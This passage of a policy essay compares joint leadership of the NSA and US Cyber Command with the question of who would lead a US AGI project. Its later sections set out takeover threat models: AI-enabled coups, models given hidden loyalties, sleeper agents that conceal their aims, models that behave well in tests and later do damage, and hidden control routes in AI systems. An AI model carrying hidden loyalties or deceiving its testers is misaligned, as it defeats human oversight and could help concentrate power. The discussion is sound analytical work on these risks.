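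The NSA also has a director of compliance, who runs its programmes for keeping its missions within the rules. But the NSA's director appoints that person, according to the statute as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of the Agency and Director of Compliance* (2026).

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. The President's Review Group thought this remit was too narrow, because the NSA collects intelligence for many other purposes. The group proposed a stronger board that would cover all foreign intelligence and take complaints from whistleblowers. Congress did not create this board, and in January 2025 President Trump removed the existing board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

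These checks could miss an abuse that uses both posts. Suppose a joint leader wanted to help a president against a political rival who did business with a foreign company. As director, he has the NSA read the company's messages. As commander, he has Cyber Command disable its servers during the election campaign. The intelligence committees might learn that the NSA was reading a foreign company's messages, and the armed services committees might learn that the command had attacked a foreign server. Neither fact would look unusual on its own. If the collection took place abroad, the court might never hear of it. Someone would have to connect the collection to the attack and ask why the joint leader had chosen this company. The Secretary of Defense could do that, but he serves the same president.

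### The Review Group's proposals

The President's Review Group recommended that the Senate confirm the NSA's director, that civilians be eligible for the job, and that the President seriously consider a civilian for the next appointment. It also recommended that someone other than the director lead Cyber Command.

The group's main worry was that military and civilian communications had merged. During the Cold War, the NSA mostly listened to equipment that ordinary Americans did not use. By 2013, soldiers, terrorists and families were using the same phones, software and networks, so a method developed for a battlefield could also affect people at home. The group accepted that intelligence collection against an enemy in wartime had to be "highly aggressive and largely unrestrained", but wrote that "the same rules do not apply on the home front". It wanted civilian leadership partly so that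 the NSA would not treat decisions about intelligence collection as purely military.

The group also warned that after another attack like that of 11 September 2001, frightened Americans might support new limits on their own privacy that would be hard to reverse. It hoped that checks inside the government would make restraint more likely, but acknowledged that no structure was a perfect safeguard.

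The group's specific argument for separate leaders was more about military organisation than liberty. It wrote that combat and intelligence were complementary but distinct, and that standard doctrine did not put intelligence in control of combat. It also argued that the NSA could support Cyber Command as it had supported US Central Command in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that Cyber Command had outgrown its initial stages. The comparison with Central Command is useful but incomplete, because that command mostly needed the NSA's reports, while Cyber Command also needed the agency's tools and access to foreign networks.

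The argument about liberty still supports having separate leaders, though less directly, because a civilian NSA director could not also lead Cyber Command. But the White House had decided to keep one person in both posts before the report arrived. The Hill's *NSA director to retain cyber war powers* noted that this decision ruled out the civilian director privacy advocates had hoped for.

In July 2014, Congress adopted the proposal to require Senate confirmation of the NSA director. The Senate had approved earlier directors, but often with little scrutiny, and it once handled a director's nomination as one of a very long list in a single day. The new rule applied from the first nomination after 1 October 2014. Mike Rogers was already in office by then, so Paul Nakasone, in 2018, was the first joint leader to take office under it.

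The 2014 law does not require the NSA director to be an officer, so a civilian could hold the job if the posts were separate. The group also wanted to move the agency's defensive arm elsewhere, because people who break into foreign systems may not want anyone to repair the flaws they use. Congress has instead given the agency more defensive work, including an Artificial Intelligence Security Center that it ordered in December 2024. Lawmakers gained more say over who becomes the joint leader without reducing what that person controls.

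### The dismissals of April 2025

On 3 April 2025 Trump fired Gen. Timothy Haugh, who had led the NSA and Cyber Command for fourteen months. Wendy Noble, Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA, lost her post the same day. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated* that the Pentagon's spokesman thanked Haugh for "decades of service" and gave no reason for the firing. According to The Record, Noble moved to the office of the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence.

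Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit. She confirmed to the Washington Post, in a report that Lawfare quotes, that she had urged Trump to dismiss the two at a meeting the day before. She then wrote on X that they had been "disloyal to President Trump" and that this was why they had lost their jobs. In the post, which Breaking Defense (2025) reproduced, she held it against Haugh that he was a Biden appointee and that Gen. Mark Milley had picked him. (Milley was the Chairman whose agreement the Pentagon had needed for a split in 2020.)

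Loomer almost certainly asked for the dismissals, but it is less certain that she caused them. A senior intelligence official and another source told CBS News that she had played a role (*Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*). Sources also said that other people around Trump had pushed for Haugh's removal. Her case that Haugh was disloyal rested on who had promoted him and included nothing about how he did his job. In March 2026 MeriTalk still described the circumstances of his dismissal as unclear.

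Trump did not have to give a reason for firing the NSA director. Executive Order 12333 requires the Secretary of Defense and the DNI to consult each other before recommending an NSA director's removal, but it preserves the President's power to end an appointment without consulting anyone. Members of Congress could only protest. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed", according to The Hill's *Trump fires NSA director and deputy after Loomer meeting*.

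None of these explanations involves Haugh using the NSA or Cyber Command for personal or partisan ends. The Snowden controversy concerned programmes that the government had approved, including the collection of telephone records under court orders, not a director pursuing a purpose of his own. A proven case of a joint leader misusing the combined posts would be strong evidence for separate leaders. The lack of a public case would be much weaker evidence for keeping one leader, because the NSA's collection and Cyber Command's attacks are secret and the joint leader controls most of the records that would connect them.

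### Eleven months under an acting head

Removing Noble along with Haugh took away the person best placed to run the NSA separately from the command. Under Gates's founding order, which may no longer have applied by 2025, she would have led the agency until the Senate approved a new officer. Instead, Lt. Gen. William Hartman, the command's deputy, took over both organizations, and Sheila Thomas, the NSA's executive director, replaced Noble.

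Hartman had led Cyber Command's national mission force before becoming its deputy commander, and few people seem to have doubted his competence. But he held the powers of both posts for eleven months without a Senate vote on whether he should. The law requires Cyber Command's commander to hold four-star rank, and Hartman held three-star rank as acting commander.

An acting head is also poorly placed to resist a president. Trump could replace any joint leader at any time, but Hartman had a further reason to please him, because he could hope for the permanent appointment until Trump nominated Rudd in December. No public evidence suggests that Hartman shaped his decisions to win the nomination, but a long acting period is a poor arrangement even if the acting head behaves well.

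The Senate caused only a small part of the delay, because more than eight of the eleven months passed before it had a nominee to consider.

### The vote on Rudd

Rudd appeared before both the Armed Services Committee and the Intelligence Committee in January 2026. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, then placed a hold on the nomination, which meant he would not let it pass without a recorded vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, brought it to the floor anyway. Senators voted 68 to 28 to proceed, according to Defense One (2026), and confirmed Rudd by 71 to 29 on 10 March.

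One of Wyden's two objections was to Rudd's inexperience. The Record reported that Rudd had spent much of his career in special operations and had no experience in cyber operations or signals intelligence. Rudd replied that the "incredible talent" at the two organisations would give him good advice, according to ExecutiveGov. That is a reasonable reply, since commanders always rely on specialists, but it is less reassuring when the specialists disagree. They often disagree about whether to attack a network or keep listening to it, and the joint leader then has to judge between them.

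The other objection concerned only the NSA. Wyden wanted Rudd to promise not to use the agency's foreign surveillance tools to spy on Americans without a judge's warrant. Rudd promised to follow the law but did not explicitly rule the practice out. His promise gave little indication of what he would do, because the law was in dispute, with Congress about to debate renewing section 702, a major surveillance authority. Still, an officer may be right not to commit himself beyond the law.

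Because one vote covered both posts, a senator who trusted Rudd to run military operations but not surveillance could not vote that way. Separate posts would probably require two confirmations, as The Record noted when the administration was considering a split. The Senate could then hold an NSA nominee to a stricter standard on privacy without leaving Cyber Command under an acting head.

After Haugh's dismissal, Nextgov/FCW's *NSA firings stoke fears of Trump installing a partisan loyalist to lead spy agency* (2025) reported concern about who would replace him. One interviewee said Congress was not "completely powerless" if Trump chose someone unqualified. Rudd's confirmation doesn't really test that claim. At least 18 of his 71 votes came from outside the Republican majority, which suggests that many of Trump's opponents did not consider him a partisan choice, whatever they thought of his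 experience. A nominee with a more political background might have found it much harder to win confirmation.

Confirmation also works as a check only once. Senators can question a nominee, extract promises and vote no, but they can't remove an officer who later breaks a promise, except through impeachment. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) observed that directors had performed the role differently "depending on what the President has requested". The President can keep changing those requests after the Senate has confirmed a director.

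### One dismissal for both organisations

There is a good argument for having a single leader who is easy to remove. If a joint leader ignores orders, hides operations or protects the NSA's intelligence collection at the expense of a war, the President can correct both organisations by removing one person. With two leaders, an investigation might first have to establish which of them was responsible, and each would have a motive to blame the other.

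The power to dismiss the joint leader is also dangerous if the President behaves badly. He can dismiss a leader who refuses an improper order and put both the surveillance and the attacks under someone more willing to carry it out. Haugh's case shows how quickly a president can remove a joint leader, though there is no evidence that Haugh had refused such an order.

Separating the posts would give only limited protection against improper orders. Suppose an order needs both organisations, like the imaginary operation against a rival's business partner, and any given officer has a 50% chance of obeying it. The chance of the order being carried out would be 50% with a joint leader and 25% with two leaders who decided independently. But a president who wanted it carried out would try to choose compliant people. If each had a 90% chance of obeying, separating the posts would reduce the risk only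 from 90% to 81%. A separate head of Cyber Command would make no difference to an order that the NSA could carry out alone, such as reading the rival's messages.

Splitting the posts could make the NSA more political. In 2025 Ezra Cohen, a veteran of Trump's first administration, was among those mentioned for a top job at the agency. The Record reported that people viewed him as a fierce Trump loyalist, and that he had celebrated the firing of Haugh and Noble and said it was time to end the dual hat. The Review Group wanted a civilian director to reassure the public that the NSA was under proper control. A civilian close to the President might have the opposite effect, and a career officer might be more independent.

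Splitting the posts between two people would not stop a president from dismissing both. Trump removed Haugh and Noble on the same day, and several National Security Council staff members also lost their jobs that week. A rule against dismissal without cause would protect a leader more directly, whether at Fort Meade or in an AGI project, but it would also protect a leader who deserved to be removed.

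Separate leaders would still make a purge slower and more visible. The President would need two willing replacements, and the Senate would probably get to question both. If he dismissed only the NSA's director, the head of Cyber Command would remain in office, would know something about the two organisations' joint work, and could tell an armed services committee about it. No such person remained in April 2025, because Trump had fired the officer who held both posts and knew both organisations best.

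## Who would lead a US government AGI project?

The US government has no AGI project, but since 2024 several authors have published plans for one or forecasts of one. They write at length about speed, money and security, and say little about who would be in charge.

### Published plans and forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, devoted a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) to what he called "The Project". He predicted that the government would be running some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. He thought AI companies might join through something like defence contracts, or through a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers, and he expected the core researchers to move to a secure site.

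Most of the chapter is a forecast for a date that has not yet arrived. But Aschenbrenner also preferred a government project to one run by a company, partly because he trusted a public chain of command, limited by the Constitution, the courts and Congress, more than he trusted the head of a company. He did not say which official would run the project under the President, or which department it would belong to. He expected military needs to come before civilian uses, and he did not propose separating the people who built the systems from those who would use them to spy or fight.

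The officer who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command has always had a lawful chain of command above him, but he can still decide a great deal alone. This is a reason to want more detail about the command of an AGI project.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, asked Congress in its 2024 annual report to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. It recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that it direct the Secretary of Defense to give the project's supplies the highest priority rating in defence purchasing. The commission named no leader or lead department, and it did not separate development from intelligence or military use. The lack of a named leader is a more serious gap in this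 recommendation than it would be in a forecast, because Congress would have to write the law.

Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran the Manhattan Project, described in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) how he also took charge of intelligence on Germany's atomic research and set up the committee that recommended Japanese targets. He answered to the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff. He thus directed the bomb's development, intelligence on a rival programme and much of the planning for the bomb's use, a wider combination of roles than the dual hat. Congress moved atomic development to a civilian commission after the war. The 2024 recommendation does not specify whether an AGI project should copy Groves's position or only his budget and urgency.

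*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a story about what they thought could happen, not a recommendation. In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain builds an AI system that seems to be working against its makers. After a whistleblower tells the press, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs down.

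OpenBrain therefore continues to develop the systems, while the committee votes on the largest decisions. The story's two endings diverge at one such vote, on whether to keep using the suspect system or slow down. This is the most detailed account of leadership in any of these works, and it puts a group in charge of the project. The President is plainly the most powerful official involved, but the story does not set out a formal reporting line from the committee to him. The uses are not separate either, since the Defense Department hires OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research long before the committee exists. A real committee of this kind would also have to rely largely on what the company told it to judge the systems.

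Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one merged project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It tentatively concluded that merging them would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several projects can check one another and the government, and a merger would remove most of those checks. On this view, splitting the leadership of a single national project would restore only some of them. Forethought did not propose a chain of command for a merged project or a way to divide its intelligence and military uses. It considered making either outcome go well more useful than pushing for a merger.

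The Genesis Mission, an existing government programme, has a clearer structure than any of these plans, although its aim is science rather than AGI. President Trump ordered the mission in November 2025. It is to train AI models on the government's scientific data and use them to speed up research. The order, which compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out and gives general leadership to the President's science adviser. The government has therefore already put a large AI effort under civilians who lead neither an intelligence agency nor a military command, though the Energy Department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons.

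### The Super Intelligence Force

A White House task force, a new centre at the NSA and a proposed military command, all from 2026, also affect who in Washington has power over AI, but none of them is an AGI project.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton also kept his job as Director of National Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members included Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition regulator); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff.

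The force coordinates policy and does not build models. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. Under a charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton is the chair and the other three are vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation.

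Clayton therefore has much less formal power over AI than Rudd has over cyber operations. He can ask Hegseth to agree to a recommendation but cannot give him an order. If the two disagree, they have to take the recommendation to the President or leave it out of the report.

### The case for Clayton

Clayton's main advantage is access to classified information. A head of AI policy needs to know what China is building, who is stealing from American companies and how the newest models could help an attacker, and the DNI is entitled to see most of what the government knows about all three. The intelligence agencies had also wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models because of cybersecurity risks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

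An arrest nine days after the appointment supports the argument. Prosecutors accused an OpenAI software engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings, including some with the government. Clayton said in an interview that the case showed how far people would go to catch up with the United States (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). The allegation is unproven, but protecting the laboratories against such theft is partly a job for counterintelligence.

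Clayton also has unusual experience for an intelligence chief. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career mostly in corporate law and financial regulation, including three and a half years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and some work on cybersecurity. He has never been an AI researcher or a technology executive. He has pointed to how financial regulators developed risk models with the companies they supervised. That experience is relevant because the administration has so far relied on a voluntary accord in which AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits.

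Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that opinion of him in Washington was mostly positive two weeks after his appointment, and that the force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. But the force had barely begun work by then, having held its first meeting on 15 October.

### Concerns about the appointment

One difficulty is that the intelligence agencies may want the same information as the regulators for a different purpose. The force is reviewing how companies tell the government about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). According to its reported charter, it will consider whether the law should require them to do so.

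Suppose an American company finds a flaw in a model that a foreign army also uses, and wants to repair it at once. The NSA might prefer a delay, because the flaw lets it read what the army's officers ask the model. This is the gain-loss problem again, except that American customers remain exposed while the agency collects intelligence. Clayton oversees intelligence programmes that would benefit from the delay, and he also leads the group that will recommend what companies must report. No public evidence suggests that he has favoured collection over repair. Ferguson, whose commission protects consumers, is well placed to object if Clayton does, but the charter makes Clayton the chair and Ferguson a vice chair.

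Clayton's daily work may also affect how he judges the race with China. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the country deal with the dangers, in remarks reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That may be right about dangers from adversaries, but it is less clear for accidents at American companies, where hurrying could make things worse. An official whose briefings are mostly about foreign threats might give too much weight to the dangers from adversaries. But Trump chose to put leadership first, and a different chair would have had the same instructions. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that Trump considered outpacing China a higher priority than public concern about AI.

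Another worry is domestic policy. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the DNI will now lead broad discussions of technology and the economy at home. Decisions about consumer protection or model standards affect Americans who have nothing to do with foreign intelligence. Clayton's post does not give him new surveillance powers, so the danger is fairly limited for now. It would grow if companies had to give sensitive information about their users or systems to a body run by the DNI.

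Democrats in Congress have objected mainly to the force's weak foundation. Representative Lori Trahan said that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorization, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Trahan's point about authorization also applies to the leadership. The Senate confirmed Clayton as DNI by 51 to 47 in July, according to Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar*, before Trump created the AI job. Senators knew that Clayton's work would involve AI, which he called a "game changer" at his hearing, but they did not vote on whether the intelligence chief should lead AI policy.

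### What has changed since October

Trump's announcement named Susie Wiles as the chief of staff to whom the force would report, but Stephen Miller, one of his most trusted advisers, replaced her on 9 November (Whisnant, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, 2026). Clayton presumably answers to Miller now. The Senate does not confirm chiefs of staff, so the President changed half of the force's reporting line without needing anyone's consent. That arrangement is normal for a White House task force, but it would be a weakness in an AGI project.

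Later that month Clayton took on a third role as acting national cyber director, the head of a White House office that Congress set up in 2021 to advise the President on cybersecurity policy. Trump had chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the post, but a White House official told MeriTalk that she could not serve in an acting capacity while the Senate considered her nomination (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Davies is to advise Clayton in the meantime.

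The official's explanation is believable, and nothing suggests a plan to expand Clayton's power. As chair of the force, he had also been working closely with the cyber office, the NSA and the Pentagon's research officials. Even so, he took on national intelligence, AI policy and cybersecurity policy in less than four months. He holds the cyber post only until the Senate confirms Davies, but the White House did not say when it would send her nomination. Temporary appointments can last a long time, as William Hartman's did at Fort Meade.

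Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, reported the appointment during a series of outages in American computer systems. Before he took over the cyber office, Clayton told lawmakers that the outages appeared to come from unrelated technical problems and upgrades rather than a coordinated attack, and he may well be right. But the person who tells the President whether a foreign state caused an outage now also leads the office that coordinates policy for preventing one. If an attack succeeded because that policy was poor, he would have reason to prefer a technical explanation. This conflict of interest is smaller than the dual hat's, because the FBI, the NSA and private companies also investigate attacks and could contradict him.

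On 3 December members of the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates on which they settled:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
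- by the same day, it is to announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, but the commitments are still voluntary. The last deadline falls a day before the report from Clayton's force is due, so the force will have to recommend a role for the government before anyone can know how well the companies' controls work.

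### The NSA's AI centre

Rudd holds both intelligence and military power, and he is giving AI its own centre in his reorganisation of the NSA. The other four centres cover China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak reports that each centre has its own chief, and that Rudd allowed only 30 days to make the changes.

The reorganisation's main purpose is to get intelligence to military users faster. At his January hearing, Rudd called speed his first priority, and his deputy at the NSA, Tim Kosiba, shares that view. Officials told Matishak that both men knew the rapid change would "break things" in the agency's bureaucracy. Past attempts give some grounds for concern. Many current and former officials consider the last reorganisation of this size, about ten years ago, a failure that created confusion. A later plan to consolidate offices was never carried out. Many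 people saw that plan as a way to keep Trump's cost-cutting office from imposing its own.

Paul Nakasone, who led both organisations until 2024, called the reorganisation "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the NSA carried it out. He stressed how quickly attackers now move. According to figures he cited at a conference in October, intruders needed hours to spread from one machine to others in 2018, and an average of 29 minutes in 2025. Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Few people know the agency as well as he does, but OpenAI could gain from the NSA's greater interest in AI.

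A separate AI centre could help the NSA judge foreign models, protect American ones or search its own intelligence. The sources Matishak quoted did not say which of these it would do, or whether it would train models itself. An AGI project would need far more computing power and researchers than such a centre is likely to have. The centre is still relevant to leadership because Cyber Command has its own growing AI programme. Rudd decides how the centre should support the command, just as he decides who gets to use the NSA's linguists and tools.

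If the AI centre developed a system that found weaknesses in a foreign army's network much faster than people can, the NSA could use those weaknesses to read messages, and Cyber Command could use them to wipe servers. Because one officer leads both organisations, that officer would choose between the two uses and decide how much of the centre's time went to each. The government would have combined AI development, intelligence and military operations under one person on a small scale, without announcing an AGI project. But a strong chief at the AI centre might win it some independence from the joint command.

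### The proposed command for autonomous systems

The Senate Armed Services Committee has suggested putting another military use of AI under a different commander. Its version of the FY2027 defence bill would let the Pentagon establish a combatant command for autonomous systems, such as drones that operate with little human control. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, MeriTalk reported, and said the command would encourage the Pentagon to "adopt the future of warfare". A four-star officer would lead the command (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Like other combatant commanders, that officer would answer to the President through the Secretary of Defense.

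The bill would authorise the command but not require it, so the Secretary could decline to create it. The command would fight with autonomous machines rather than build general AI. But a drone commander with no second job at the NSA would have to request the agency's intelligence, as the regional commanders do. How well that worked would be further evidence about the dual hat.

The same bill would also combine posts by creating an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, who would serve as both the Pentagon's chief information officer and the Secretary's principal cyber adviser. These jobs fit together better than spying and attacking do, because both concern how the department manages its technology. Still, the senators evidently had no general objection to giving one official several jobs, and decided case by case which to combine.

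Congress had not settled the bill by late November, and the final version may not include either proposal.

The government may get money for computing hardware before anyone decides who would lead an AGI project. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its FY2027 defence request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about six times the $7.7 billion the Pentagon requested for all cyberspace operations. The money could provide some of the computing power an AGI project would need, but it would not create one, because the Pentagon could spend it on storage, ordinary software or running models bought from companies.

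The funding is far from certain. The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that needs its own vote under special budget rules. The Legal 500 expects Democrats, who have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, to lead both chambers in the next Congress. If Congress provides the money, it could require the Secretary of Defense to say who will control the new data centres and whether the NSA and Cyber Command will share them. This would be easier to settle before the two organisations depend on the same machines.

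## How far does the comparison with an AGI project hold?

The dual hat is a fairly close precedent for deciding who should control the Pentagon's new data centres, if Congress pays for them, but a looser one for the leadership of an AGI project. The officials and lawyers who argued about the dual hat were thinking of linguists, servers and malware, so most of the parallels with AGI are inferences from their experience, and some are weaker than they look.

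### Where the two cases resemble each other

Cyber Command began with few people and tools of its own and borrowed both from the NSA. A government office that wanted to use AGI for spying or fighting would probably start the same way, because few people know how to train the most advanced models and the hardware is very expensive. But an AGI project could share a model more easily than the NSA can lend a linguist, because it could copy the model and keep the original. The borrowing office would need only enough chips to run its copy. It would still depend on the project for each new model, however, and the faster the models improved, the harder it would be for the office to become independent.

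Defenders of the dual hat say that one leader decides faster, and for some decisions in an AGI project they would probably be right. If a foreign state stole the newest model, someone would have to decide within hours whether to warn companies, strike back or quietly watch the thieves. A single leader's speed matters less in deciding whether a model is ready for use, because that depends mostly on tests, which take as long under one leader as under two.

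The two cases are most alike in how disputes end. The head of the NSA and Cyber Command can settle a dispute between them without telling a superior, but two staffs with different professional interests still argue first. If AI systems did most of the staff work in an AGI project, and the project had trained them all to serve its leader's aims, there might be no such argument and no dissenting memo for an investigator to find later.

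Putting an AGI project under one leader could also outlast its original justification, as the dual hat outlasted Cyber Command's early years, though perhaps for a different reason. Officials in 2025 feared that separating and rebuilding the two organisations would take years. An AGI project could copy its models for a second organisation much sooner, if the chips were available. The harder problem might be political, because the leader would have the best AI advice in the government on how to keep the job.

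### Using a secret capability or hiding it

An AGI project would face its own version of the gain-loss decision. If it secretly trained a model that could find serious flaws in almost any network software within minutes, its leader would have to choose between using the flaws to attack, using them to spy, and letting the manufacturers fix them.

An attack through a compromised server usually ends the attacker's access to it, but an AGI model could find another flaw the next day. The main risk of using the model would be revealing that it exists, since a foreign government that worked this out might speed up its own programme or try to steal the model. A leader might therefore avoid using it for attacks for a long time, but see little reason for restraint once the secret was out.

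As well as protecting sources, secrecy in an AGI project would hide from Congress and the public how powerful the project's leader had become. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists secret AI development among the things that could stop people from noticing and opposing a concentration of power.

The dual hat is a less useful precedent for decisions about safety. The joint leader must judge whether an attack is worthwhile, but he rarely has to consider whether his software will follow instructions. In an AGI project, testers might estimate a 5% chance that a new model would act against its instructions on military networks, while the operations staff promised a six-month lead over China. A leader who wanted to deploy the model could look for a more favorable estimate, as in any gain-loss decision.

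A commander who attacks a network finds out fairly soon whether the enemy noticed, but a model that had learned to behave well during tests might do serious damage before there was any warning. Testers who work for the project's leader would also find it hard to report that he had tampered with the model. The precedent therefore probably understates the case for having someone other than the leader decide whether a system is safe.

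### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Cyber Command acts through thousands of people, any of whom can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on leaders. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and this need spreads power through a society. A leader who could replace all of these people with AI systems would no longer have to persuade them to cooperate.

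Davidson explained the military part of the argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh thinks that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince each soldier that the others have already accepted the new government, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. A tenth of an army can succeed this way, even if most of the rest would have resisted if they had known how many others opposed the coup.

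Davidson said that plotters would find it hard to win over American soldiers, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another. Robots that replaced them would have whatever loyalties someone gave them, and he thought that current law might allow the government to program them to obey the President. Ten percent of the robots, secretly serving the plotters, would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

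The three authors worry about AI systems that openly obey one person, systems that secretly obey one person while appearing to serve the public, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. These dangers reinforce one another. For example, an official with sole access to the best model could use it to give the next model a hidden loyalty that no outside tester could find. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but hiding a loyalty from a determined military tester would be much harder.

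In the paper's hypothetical scenario, the United States puts its most advanced AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, in 2030. Its head, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The armed forces install these models in drones and tanks. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

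This story is invented and doesn't show how likely such a coup is, but it does show a limit of the precedent. The quickest check on the joint leader at Fort Meade has been dismissal, which works because deputies, technicians and guards stop obeying someone who has lost the post. If Reeves's systems had replaced those people, he would have stayed in control even after the President fired him.

Secrecy also becomes easier with fewer people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If 300 people know of an improper operation and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one will is about 95%. If AI systems do the work and only five people know, the chance is about 5%.

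However, human refusal is an unreliable check. Many people at the NSA presumably knew about its collection of telephone records before Snowden's leaks, but the government had approved it, so they had little reason to consider resisting.

People are more likely to resist a flagrant order. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to Lawfare, prosecutors say he told the military to break in and open fire if necessary. Legislators and other citizens blocked the way, and the soldiers had to choose whether to obey. The Assembly voted against martial law within hours. At least three generals had apparently helped plan the operation, so the chain of command alone would not have stopped it.

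*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for this kind of disobedience. Commanders will want to replace human operators with systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper. Many drones and other weapons can already engage targets automatically, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes. Cyber operators may be easier to replace than infantry because they work entirely on computers. If so, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command could, sooner than most generals, have a workforce that never refuses orders.

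### Replies to the argument

A concentration of power need not end in catastrophe, so, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, anyone who predicts one should also explain how the power would become harmful and why the means of correcting it would fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain this fairly well for soldiers and civil servants, but less well for courts, legislators, voters and rival companies, who might act while the government still needed its human staff.

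Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, where she concedes that power may stay distributed without any special effort. AI might level off before it becomes powerful enough, or existing institutions might respond in time. A would-be dictator might also be afraid to rely on AI that could turn on him. She still thinks the danger is high enough to be very concerning. She raises these objections as a supporter of the argument, so they don't replace an independent critique.

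One reader of the authors' summary on LessWrong, an online forum, suggested training models to resist anyone who tries to misuse them, and never producing a version that obeys every instruction. That would restore some ability to refuse orders even without human staff. Another reader replied that people might be unable to correct such a model if its values turned out to be wrong. Generals would probably object too, since a model that refused a lawful order in wartime could lose them a battle.

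Another reader feared hackers as much as leaders, because an outsider might impersonate a trusted official or secretly alter the training code. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar route to "snap coups", in which a hacker or a single engineer hides a way of taking control in a very powerful system. Choosing a leader carefully would therefore not be enough to protect an AGI project.

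In reply, one reader raised the possibility that leaders could use the fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. This is quite plausible. Someone could accuse an honest head of an AGI project of secret loyalties as easily as Loomer accused Haugh of disloyalty.

### Rivals, companies and fast-changing models

When Cyber Command planned its attack on Islamic State's propaganda, the CIA and the FBI had the knowledge and standing to object. But if there were only one AGI project, there might be no other organisation able to judge its claims. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case in which the first project to build AGI improves so quickly that it becomes a world government in practice. It also allows that competitors might soon catch up.

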